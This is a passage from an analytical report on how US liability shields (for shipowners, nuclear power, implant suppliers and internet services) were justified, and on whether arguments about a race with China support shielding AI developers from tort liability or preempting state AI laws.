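# How national race arguments shaped liability shields for past technologies, and what that predicts for AI

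## How liability enforces safety, and how a law can limit it

A liability shield is a law that reduces what an injured person can recover from the firm that caused the harm. Congress has enacted shields for shipowners (1851), nuclear power (1957), commercial rocket launches (1988), makers of light aircraft (1994) and internet services (1996). Proposals to protect developers of artificial intelligence, or to displace the state laws that bind them, came before Congress in 2025 and 2026. Supporters of such laws have often argued that the industry would otherwise lose ground to a named foreign rival, an argument this report calls race framing. How much race framing helped pass each law, and what happened to safety afterwards, have to be assessed separately for each case. Both assessments depend on understanding how liability affects a firm that has no shield.

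### From an injury to a judgment

In the United States, an injured person can sue for money under tort law, the body of rules on wrongful harm. Most of it is state law, and judges built much of it case by case. The most common claim is negligence. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists what the plaintiff must ordinarily prove: that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind courts recognize, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that sort of injury.

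The best-known test for how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, on a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, ran onto a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability follows if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Many precautions only reduce a risk, and for those the economist Steven Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation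 of Liability Insurance* (2000) uses a matching benchmark for an injurer's care, under which a precaution is justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

Under the stricter rule for defective products, a commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by a defect that existed at the time of sale, no matter how careful the seller was. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts have given for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure the loss more easily than a consumer can.

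In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a liability claim that had gone all the way to a jury verdict. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein, the drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her forearm. Levine settled with the clinic and then sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, for negligence and under strict liability. She argued that the label failed to tell clinicians to use an intravenous drip, which almost entirely removes the risk. After a five-day trial, a Vermont jury found that Wyeth was negligent, that the inadequate warning made the drug a defective product, and that the clinician's actions had not broken the chain of causation. It set damages at $7.4 million.

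Wyeth argued in its defense that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. In cases like this, a federal agency decides in advance what a firm may sell and with what warnings, and a state jury decides afterwards whether the firm should have done better. The Court held that the FDA's approval was not a complete defense, so Wyeth had to satisfy both the agency and the jury. Congress had never written a clause barring lawsuits over prescription drugs, and an FDA rule let manufacturers strengthen a warning without waiting for permission.

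### Three pressures on a firm

The most familiar way liability encourages safety is by making a firm bear the expected cost of accidents, which is the probability of an accident times the likely payment. The firm has a reason to spend on safety whenever doing so lowers that cost by more than the amount spent. Strict liability also affects whether a firm runs the activity at all, because even a careful firm must pay for the accidents that remain.

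Lawsuits also force the disclosure of documents. Once a judge lets a case proceed, each side can demand the other's internal records and question its staff under oath, in a stage called discovery. Levine's trial record included years of correspondence between Wyeth and the FDA, and she presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections. Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967 and told the FDA, so the agency already knew of the risk, but the suit put the accumulated cases before a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court majority made a broader claim, that state suits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and give manufacturers a reason to disclose risks promptly. It noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about their own products. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the opinion includes no measurement of the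 effect. Justice Breyer, concurring, added that tort law can also interfere with the particular set of cautions an agency wants on a label, and noted the argument that it sometimes raises prices so much that sick people can't afford the drugs they need.

Insurers supply the remaining pressure. Because they pay the claims, they have their own reason to inspect a firm, charge more for bad practice, or refuse cover. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that this works only to the extent that the insurer can see what the firm is doing. An insurer can easily check that a utility has installed a safety device, but it is hard to check how well the utility trains its nuclear plant operators. When care is hard to check, insurance weakens the firm's motive to take it, since someone else pays for the accident. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that private insurers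 do well with harms that have identifiable victims and measurable losses, and that major insurers have begun to pilot policies for chatbot errors. The size of the hazard also limits private cover, and for nuclear accidents the state often has to pay above the insurers' ceiling.

Lawsuits, insurers and regulators together enforce safety. A liability shield weakens the pressure from lawsuits and usually from insurers, but regulators keep their powers unless the same statute or a later one limits them.

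### The kinds of shield

Legislators have several ways to write a shield, and they differ in which pressures survive.

| Shield | What the law does | Expected cost | Disclosure in court | Insurers' terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity | Bars a class of lawsuits altogether | Gone for that class | Mostly gone, because courts dismiss the suits early | Gone: little left to insure |
| Cap | Allows lawsuits but limits the total a firm must pay | Gone above the cap | Remains | Remain up to the cap |
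| Indemnity | Commits the government to pay claims above a set amount in the firm's place | Gone above that amount | Remains | Remain up to that amount |
| Statute of repose | Ends a maker's liability a fixed number of years after delivery | Gone for older products | Gone for older products | Gone for older products |
| Conditional safe harbor | Shields a firm only while it meets stated duties | Reduced while the firm complies | Partly remains, because plaintiffs can dispute compliance | Weaker, unless the duties include insurance |
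| Preemption | Displaces state law with federal law | Gone only if the displaced law includes damages | Same condition | Same condition |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* defines a liability cap as a rule under which damages equal the harm when the harm is below the cap, and equal the cap otherwise. The firm pays the same as before for small accidents and saves money only when the harm exceeds the cap. Discovery remains formally available but is probably weaker, since a lawyer working for a share of the award has less reason to fund an expensive case when many victims must split a fixed sum. Hand's barge case involved a cap. The tug's owner had petitioned to limit its liability, a privilege of shipowners, and the court had to work out who would bear the shortfall if the limited fund ran out.

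For the firm, an indemnity works much like a cap, but victims are far better off because the Treasury pays the damages the firm doesn't. Congress combined the two in the 1957 nuclear law. An indemnity also puts the government in the place of a private insurer, and depending on the statute, it may inspect the firm and charge for the risk.

A repose period runs from delivery of the product, so the right to sue can expire before anyone is hurt. The ordinary deadline for filing suit usually runs from the injury or the victim's discovery of it. The 1994 aircraft law set the repose period at 18 years. If a manufacturer finds a defect in aircraft older than that, liability gives it little reason to fix the defect unless newer aircraft share the part.

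The duties a conditional safe harbor imposes matter more than the protection it gives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a safe harbor for AI. Developers would opt in to oversight by government-authorized private bodies, which would certify that the developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would be protected from tort liability when users misuse their systems. The private bodies would take over much of the work juries and insurers do now, so the scheme could be no stricter than its certifiers.

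Preemption is the hardest kind of limit to judge from its name. Congress can displace a state's safety statutes and leave damages suits untouched, in which case all three pressures remain. It can also displace the suits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that FDA approval of a medical device before sale blocks many state claims against its maker. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* describes the manufacturer as "immune" from those claims, and for them preemption has the same effect as immunity.

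A statute can have this effect without mentioning lawsuits. John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, alleging that it had caused his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and that the label should have carried a cancer warning. A jury awarded him $1.25 million. The federal pesticide law forbids states to impose "requirements for labeling or packaging" that add to or differ from the federal ones, and in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) a seven-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Durnell's claim would impose such a requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto, unlike Wyeth, could not lawfully add one on its own. Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the federal requirement was the statute's continuing ban on inadequate labels, which Missouri law matched. Hjelmaas,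 in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects the ruling to close off the main theory in thousands of similar cases, and expects industries whose statutes have similar wording to invoke it. A bill that preempts "state requirements" may therefore also bar damages suits.

### One precaution, with and without a cap

Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected harm from $10 million a year to $5 million. That saving exceeds its cost, so by Hand's test the plant should have it. Whether the firm buys it depends on how much the firm would have to pay after an accident. The table assumes strict liability and a cap of $560 million, the figure in the 1957 nuclear law, and treats the firm as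 paying the full capped sum.

| Firm and rule | Most it can pay | Expected yearly liability | With the precaution | Yearly saving | Worth $3 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can pay in full, no cap | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Can pay in full, capped | $560 million | $0.56 million | $0.28 million | $0.28 million | No |
| Worth $1 billion, no cap | $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |

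The bottom row shows what Shavell calls the judgment proof problem. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so it treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Bankruptcy therefore caps liability even without a statute, and Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats limited assets and legal caps as two sources of the same threshold. For the $1 billion firm, the statutory cap lowers the saving from $0.5 million to $0.28 million. That would discourage a precaution priced between those two figures, but the firm would not have bought the $3 million one even without the cap. The cap matters more to the victims, who would share $560 million instead of up to $1 billion. For a firm able to pay in full, the same cap removes $4.72 million of a $5 million incentive. In this example, the precaution starts to pay for itself once the firm has $6 billion at stake. A cap above that figure would not change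 the decision, and a cap below it would change the decision only for firms worth more than $6 billion.

A negligence rule lessens the problem. A firm that takes the proper precaution owes nothing under that rule, so the precaution saves it the whole expected liability instead of half. Shavell proves that, in general, firms begin to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, and that this level is below the harm they might cause. In this example, the threshold falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. The $1 billion firm still would not take the precaution, because it would spend $3 million to save $1 million in expected liability.

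The type of precaution also matters, as Dari Mattiacci stresses. Suppose a $3 million measure halves the size of an accident, to $5 billion, without changing its probability. Society gains the same $5 million a year, but the capped firm gains nothing because it pays $560 million for an accident of either size. On this arithmetic, caps most weaken the incentive to take measures that contain a disaster once it has begun.

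They also affect which plants exist. With the precaution, this plant costs $8 million a year in safety spending and remaining expected harm. If it earns only $2 million a year before those costs, an owner facing full liability would close it, while an owner protected by the cap would keep it open because the owner's expected cost would be only $0.56 million a year.

Real firms have more to lose than this calculation includes. An accident can destroy the plant, bring in the regulator and end careers. The uncapped case may also overstate liability, because it assumes that victims could recover the whole $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue.

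Insurance could in principle fix the bankruptcy problem, but a thinly funded firm has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the $1 billion firm would never bear itself. Legislators can make cover compulsory, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it, and tends to weaken care otherwise. It may also shut out some firms that ought to operate but have few assets. If the insurer can verify the $3 million precaution, taking it lowers the premium by $5 million, so the firm takes it. If the insurer cannot verify it, the precaution doesn't change the premium and the firm has no financial reason to take it.

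## The race argument for a liability shield, premise by premise

If a liability cap leads a plant owner to drop a worthwhile precaution, the cap needs a justification beyond the plant itself. One possible justification is race framing, the claim that Congress must relax a rule or protect a firm because a named foreign rival would otherwise pull ahead. Supporters of a shield seldom rely on this claim alone, and several of their other arguments sound much like it.

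### What counts as race framing

Race framing requires a foreign rival and a prediction that the rival gains if Congress does not help. An argument for the shield isn't race framing if it would be just as good with no other country making the product.

Some arguments for a liability shield would work even without a foreign rival. One is that an industry is too young to bear the costs of a mature one. Another is that it can't get private insurance or something else it needs. In 1998, for example, Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials for medical implants from liability, provided they took no part in designing or making the devices. According to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, the purpose was to make suppliers willing to sell again. A third argument is that inventors or speakers at home need room to experiment.

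The argument from military need is the most similar to race framing, since armed forces imply an enemy. But people who make it usually worry that the forces would go without something, which can happen even if no foreign industry makes it well. The argument becomes race framing when the speaker adds that the enemy will have a better version or have it sooner.

Real speeches mix these together. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee debated antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford 2024) collects some of the objections. Steve Chabot said this was no way to innovate "if we want to compete with China," and Eric Swalwell warned that the bills would make the country less competitive, "particularly to China." Both statements are race framing, unlike Darrell Issa's warning that the bills would slow innovation.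 Zoe Lofgren's reference to unnamed "international competitors" falls just outside the definition, though a looser one could reasonably include it.

The word "competitive" in a law does not by itself show that the law rests on a race argument. The 1996 law that gave internet services immunity declares a policy of preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation." The clause refers to competition among services in an open market and presents government regulation as the threat. No foreign country would gain from a different rule, so the clause fails the test. Even talk of "competitiveness" between nations may not imply a rival. The economist Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, notes that some people might use the term as "a poetic way of saying productivity."

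### Evidence that the argument mattered

Finding race framing in a legislative record is much easier than determining whether it affected the outcome. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings in the statute | Both chambers accepted the rival as an official reason for the law | Findings cost nothing to add, and members vote on the whole bill |
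| Committee report | The committee's majority tied a particular clause to the rival | Staff usually draft it, and the full chamber does not vote on it |
| Sponsor's floor statement | The sponsor expected the argument to win support | It is one member's account of a bill with many supporters |
| Industry testimony | Firms thought the argument would help them | Firms gain from the shield, and the record may not show who was persuaded |
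| Account given years later | How participants or advocates came to explain the law | Memory fades, and the speaker may want the law as a precedent |

The ranking is rough, since a committee report that explains why a liability cap was set at a particular amount can be more useful than a stock phrase in the findings.

Industry testimony ranks low as evidence because the speakers have so much to gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critique of the US-China race narrative, according to which many of its promoters benefit directly, including through ["permissive regulatory changes"]. That doesn't make the argument false, but we would expect them to make it in testimony whether or not it was true.

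An advocate's later account is even weaker evidence of motive. Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025 on *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*. He credited the internet policies of the 1990s with putting the country on a "stronger geopolitical footing." Even if the policies had that effect, Congress may have adopted them for other reasons.

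If the race argument influenced a liability shield, the law's text should show signs of it. A drafter worried about insurance will tend to cap liability near the amount of coverage that insurers offer. A drafter worried about a rival country has reason to limit the shield to domestic firms, match the rival's terms, or end the protection once the danger passes. If one of these rival-related clauses entered a bill after the race argument came up, the argument probably influenced it.

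Influence on votes is harder to establish. The best evidence would be members of Congress who opposed an earlier version and then switched, citing the rival, or a sponsor's private vote count showing such switches. A near-identical bill that failed before the rival appeared would also help, if little else had changed. Shields that Congress passed for unrelated reasons, like the one for implant suppliers, are evidence against this influence because they show that a shield can pass without a race.

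By these standards the 2021 remarks are suggestive at most. They show that members of both parties thought China worth mentioning, and Bradford treats them as a sign that belief in a trade-off between regulation and innovation helped keep Congress from acting. But she also describes relentless lobbying and objections about privacy and security, any of which could have stopped the bills. An argument can also be repeated without having influence. Supporters of a 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned of losing to China, and the Senate still rejected it 99 to 1, as Dorsey (2025) recalls in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*.

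### The argument in full

Whether the argument moved votes is separate from whether it is any good. Stated in full, it has five premises:

1. A foreign rival is close enough to overtake the home industry.
2. Liability slows the home industry materially.
3. The rival's firms do not bear the same liability.
4. Falling behind would cost the country more than the harm that a shield leaves undeterred or unpaid.
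5. A shield is a better remedy than a subsidy, public insurance or a safety standard.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. For example, even a very dangerous rival doesn't justify a shield if liability isn't slowing the domestic industry.

Thierer's testimony is a nearly complete modern version of the argument. He told the subcommittee that American AI developers were caught between European regulation and a rush of state bills, more than 1,000 in under five months. He asked members to picture a founder in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and "liability threats." He argued that these pressures would deny Americans the benefits of AI and undercut the effort to stay ahead of China, so Congress should impose a "learning period moratorium" on state AI regulation. Some of this is the young-industry argument that a moratorium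 would give innovators breathing space, and some is the case for domestic innovation, but he also appeals to China explicitly and returns to it through the end of the testimony.

Thierer's testimony gives the third premise the least support. China is the competitor, but his cautionary evidence comes from Europe, which he says decimated its technology sector by over-regulating it. He does not discuss the rules Chinese developers must follow.

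He also stops short of asking for a liability shield. He says existing remedies, including product-defect law and the common law, would protect consumers during a moratorium. A shield would restrict the tort suits that provide those remedies, so his answer gives legislators a reason to keep them. Legislators who think tort suits also hold back the founder in the garage can't rely on that answer. His testimony therefore supports preempting AI-specific state rules much better than it supports limiting damages.

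### How close the rival is

The claim that China is close to the US in AI rests largely on test scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University figures from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. In those figures, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap was 2.7% in Stanford's next annual index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

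The gap looks larger and steadier when measured in time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and that every frontier model in that period came from the United States. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls. Both kinds of measurement can be right, since users may barely prefer the better of two good answers while harder tests still separate the models. Both place China a close second, and the time-based figures give little sign that it is about to pass the United States.

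A different objection is that China isn't running this race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the real race is among mostly American companies. The objection works better against claims about superintelligence than against claims about industry. Abiri, a critic of the race argument, quotes Xi Jinping in 2018 ordering China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. A rival can also take markets or gain military advantages without sharing the goal of superintelligence.

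The race framing could also create the rival it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the dangers of an actual race from those of the rhetoric, and warn that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They grant that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. *Triple Risk* argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to once the narrative takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a Cambridge essay collection, whose contributors think the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. Making the race argument would carry this risk even if its first premise were true.

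The narrowness of the gap also creates a difficulty for people who cite it to justify a shield. Abiri points out that China narrowed the gap although the United States had about ten times the computing infrastructure and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment against $9.3 billion. If rivals catch up that easily, a temporary speedup from weaker rules won't produce a lasting lead. Defenders answer that chips, data centers and established platforms can make a lead last. China's steady lag since 2023 gives them some support, and so does Ahmed's report that export controls hurt Chinese labs, which is hard to reconcile with Abiri's view that such controls do little. Defenders could also say that the aim is to stay a few months ahead indefinitely, which is coherent but would require keeping the weaker rules indefinitely too.

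### Whether liability slows the home industry

The classic statement comes from Michael Porter's 1990 book on more than 100 industries, which called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation" and recommended an overhaul. The best evidence for his claim is Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, though the mechanism it found is unexpected.

In the late 1980s, serious problems appeared with certain jaw implants. Their leading maker, Vitek, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Patients also sued suppliers over silicone breast implants. Large chemical companies earned little from implants and now faced large, unpredictable liability, so many stopped selling to implant makers of every kind. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents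 for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell 36% relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own polymer research did not decline significantly. A rough calculation put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before counting any benefit from fewer failures.

Other studies found the opposite of what Porter's claim would predict. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, relative to their size. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. One explanation is that liability creates demand for safer designs. The Viscusi and Moore result is a correlation, however, and firms with riskier new products may need more of both research and insurance.

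The most direct evidence on suits against manufacturers is more mixed. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a major set of lawsuits was active, defendants were about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category to the FDA. Competitors' applications in that category also fell, but by less. The decline did not spread to neighboring categories, firms' patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the suits were less often associated with deaths and injuries.

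These findings are less reassuring in a race. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and a firm slowed for that long could lose its lead to a rival seven months behind. A decline confined to one product category also matters more when the race is over that category. But firms that keep patenting and build safer products may come out of the litigation stronger, and results from medical devices may not apply to another industry.

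The implant study suggests that the second premise is most likely to hold when a supplier serves many markets, the harms are hard to predict, and the small firms downstream go bankrupt when claims arrive, leaving the supplier as the only defendant worth suing. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. A developer whose general-purpose model is built into thousands of start-ups' products is in a position somewhat like DuPont's. The two are less alike if those start-ups bring in much of the developer's revenue, because the developer then has a reason to keep selling to them and to make its model safer.

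Comparisons between countries are less informative. Anupam Chander, a legal scholar whom Bradford discusses, argues that reduced liability for online intermediaries, together with weak privacy law, helped American internet firms grow. Bradford attributes Europe's weaker technology sector to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and an immigration policy that does little to attract talent. Those causes make it hard to blame regulation for the whole gap, but liability rules could still have contributed to it. The two economies differ in so many ways that comparing them probably can't isolate the effect of those rules.

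### Whether the rival escapes the burden

Industry statements often assume the third premise. Bradford quotes Google's complaint that an American antitrust bill would handicap domestic companies while leaving foreign ones "free to innovate." Abiri quotes the investor and White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote in January 2025 that the previous administration had "hamstrung" American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added that China obviously would not.

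China regulates AI, and in some respects did so first. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm filings. Abiri, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for its assessment. But Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. So Chinese labs may still face lighter regulation, though the claim that they face none is wrong.

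None of those rules concerns damages suits, which are what a liability shield would limit. In those suits, a firm's nationality matters less than where it sells. Someone injured in Ohio by a Chinese product can generally sue under Ohio law, just as with an American product. Getting a foreign company into court and collecting damages can be much harder, however. That gives the foreign firm a real advantage, though Congress could reduce it by requiring foreign sellers to post security. Abroad, American and Chinese companies both mostly face the liability law of the country where they sell.

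The premise is therefore strongest for costs that fall on American firms wherever they compete, such as a lawsuit that drains a research budget or an accident during development. In the implant case, supply disruption was another such cost. Foreign implant makers could turn to foreign polymer suppliers, and Galasso and Luo found that American firms' implant patenting fell significantly even relative to foreign firms'. This is good evidence that domestic liability can hurt domestic firms more than their foreign rivals. But the disadvantage came from losing a supplier, and Congress could address it by protecting suppliers while leaving device makers fully liable.

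### What falling behind would cost

Krugman's essay is the standard attack on the idea that nations compete economically the way companies do. He argues that Coca-Cola's gain is largely Pepsi's loss, but that when Japan becomes more productive, Americans get better and cheaper imports and a richer market for their exports. He tested this by comparing ordinary real output per hour worked with a version that valued exports by the imports they could buy. The second measure would fall behind the first if the country had to sell its goods ever more cheaply to keep up with rivals.

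| Period | Annual growth in output per hour | Annual growth in purchasing power per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

Growth in living standards slowed sharply after 1973. Slower domestic productivity growth accounted for 91% of the slowdown, so losing ground to foreign competitors could explain only a small part of it.

ITIF (2011), a technology policy think tank, replied that refusing to believe in a race is a sure sign of losing it. It cited lost manufacturing jobs and its own ranking, which placed the United States last among 40 countries and regions in improving innovation competitiveness. The ranking doesn't answer Krugman, because it measures improvement relative to others, and the dispute is about whether relative position affects living standards. Hay (2012), in *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, criticizes Krugman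 more carefully, arguing that policy-makers never understood competitiveness in quite the way he assumed.

Krugman accepts that countries always compete for status and power, and says only that this is different from a threat to the standard of living. The fourth premise is therefore weak for a purely commercial product, because lost market share hurts particular firms and workers but is a poor reason to leave injured people without compensation. The premise could be true for a technology that decides military strength, and this is the case that advocates of racing in AI emphasize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports the argument for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, though it opposes such a race.

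Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing advanced AI before authoritarian ones do.

Even a very large stake is not enough by itself. Let L be the loss from falling behind, q the amount by which the shield lowers the chance of that loss, and H the extra harm the shield allows, including whatever weight one gives to leaving victims uncompensated. The premise holds when q times L is greater than H. If falling behind would cost $100 billion and the shield adds $2 billion of harm, the shield has to lower the chance of falling behind by more than two percentage points. Thierer's testimony and the company statements that Abiri collects are almost entirely about L and include no estimate of q, which depends on how much liability slows the industry.

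The harm may also grow with the stake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to build artificial superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has reason to start a war before it loses, and the winner may be unable to control what it has built. This argument applies to a government racing for superintelligence and has little bearing on a shield for ordinary product injuries. But an advocate who bases L on decisive weapons must also count accidents with those weapons in H.

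Dorsey, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accepts that the US is in a race with China but disagrees about how to win it. Dorsey argues that the country whose people use the technology will win, and that China can order adoption while Americans have to be persuaded. Americans are wary, with 39% seeing AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% in China. Dorsey cites a survey in which 81% said laws or regulations on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. If Dorsey is right, the fourth premise rests on a false opposition, because the harm a shield permits would itself slow the country down.

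The evidence for this argument is thin. Survey answers about trust are a weak guide to what people will use, and the questions covered regulation and assurance but not whether victims can sue. Social media, Dorsey's warning about immunity, fits the argument poorly because Americans adopted it in enormous numbers while its immunity was in force. Trust probably matters more to hospitals and banks deciding whether to buy, and they do care who pays when something goes wrong.

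### A shield or some other help

If the first four premises are true, Congress has a reason to help the industry but still has to choose how. In the earlier example, a $3 million precaution halves a plant's 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars a year, assuming the firm can pay for an accident in full.

| Policy | Precaution taken? | Firm | Taxpayers | Victims | Total |
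| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full liability | Yes | 8.00 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| $560 million cap | No | 0.56 | 0 | 9.44 | 10 |
| Full liability plus a $7.44 million grant | Yes | 0.56 | 7.44 | 0 | 8 |
| Cap plus indemnity | No | 0.56 | 9.44 | 0 | 10 |
| Cap, indemnity and a rule requiring the precaution | Yes | 3.28 | 4.72 | 0 | 8 |

The cap and the grant are each worth $7.44 million to the firm. The cap costs victims $9.44 million, more than the firm gains, because the firm stops taking a precaution that was worth more than it cost. Under the grant, the firm keeps taking the precaution and taxpayers pay for the relief, which seems fairer if the whole country is supposed to benefit from winning the race.

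Defenders of shields have two good replies. First, a grant needs an appropriation every year and officials to decide who gets it, whereas a shield covers every firm in the industry and never appears in the budget. That omission appeals to legislators, but it makes the cost harder to count. Second, and more importantly, a firm that receives a $7.44 million grant still has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion, even with the precaution in place. Investors may refuse to finance a plant with that risk even if the average cost is bearable. This kind of uncertainty drove polymer suppliers out of the implant market, and a modest subsidy might not have kept them there.

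Public insurance addresses uncertainty about ruinous liability and still pays victims, but on its own it leaves the firm as careless as a liability cap alone would. Adding a safety rule restores precaution. The combination also works for a firm with few assets, which would ignore most of its liability anyway and could take a grant without becoming safer. Its weakness is that the regulator must know which precautions are worth requiring and be willing to enforce them.

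Critics of safety standards usually complain that they cause delay. Abiri responds that the median review time for American drug approvals fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress modernized the process in 1992 and later reforms followed. These figures show that a well-resourced agency can become much faster. Abiri also suggests that regulation can speed up innovation overall, but review times alone can't establish that, because review is only one part of developing a drug. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules impose real burdens, citing more than $50 billion a year in added costs from the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law.

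A federal standard can also shield firms from liability. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over medical devices that had passed the strictest review dropped after the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that FDA approval blocks many state claims. Dorsey wants Congress to follow the same order for AI, passing federal standards first and then preempting conflicting state laws. This would give firms one set of rules and give the public federal standards in exchange for the state laws it lost. The wording of the preemption clause would determine whether victims could still sue.

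The best evidence for choosing a shield is the 1998 law for implant suppliers. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting recovered gradually, beginning four to five years after the law passed. They call this analysis illustrative, and other causes could have contributed over such a long delay. The law also protected only companies that sold a raw material and had no other role in the device. It left liability with the manufacturers, who could make the product safer. Shielding the manufacturers themselves would need a stronger case.

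Rivalries also end, and a shield that Congress adopts because of a rivalry should be able to end when the rivalry does. The AI moratorium in the 2025 House bill would have run for ten years. Under a sunset clause like that, supporters who want to renew the shield have to show again that the rival is still close. If they ask for permanent protection, they need a reason that would hold even without the rival, and by the test at the start, that reason is not race framing.

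## The 1851 cap on shipowners' damages and the rivalry with Britain

On March 3, 1851, Congress passed *An Act to limit the Liability of Ship-Owners, and for other Purposes*, now usually called the Limitation of Liability Act. It is the oldest of the federal shields, and because it has no sunset clause, shipowners can still use it, and do. The act caps what an owner must pay for a loss that occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge." The cap equals the value of the owner's interest in the ship plus the "freight then pending," meaning what the voyage earned for carrying cargo and passengers.

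An owner has privity or knowledge if he took part in the fault or knew of the danger. Courts disagreed for decades about an owner who merely ought to have known. A captain's careless steering did not lift the cap, because the owner was not the one at fault. Claimants have to prove negligence, and the owner has to prove that he lacked privity or knowledge. If the claims exceed the cap, the claimants share the money in proportion to their losses. The act also exempts owners from liability for cargo destroyed by fire, unless the owner personally caused the fire, deliberately or through neglect.

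### Why a sunken ship leaves so little

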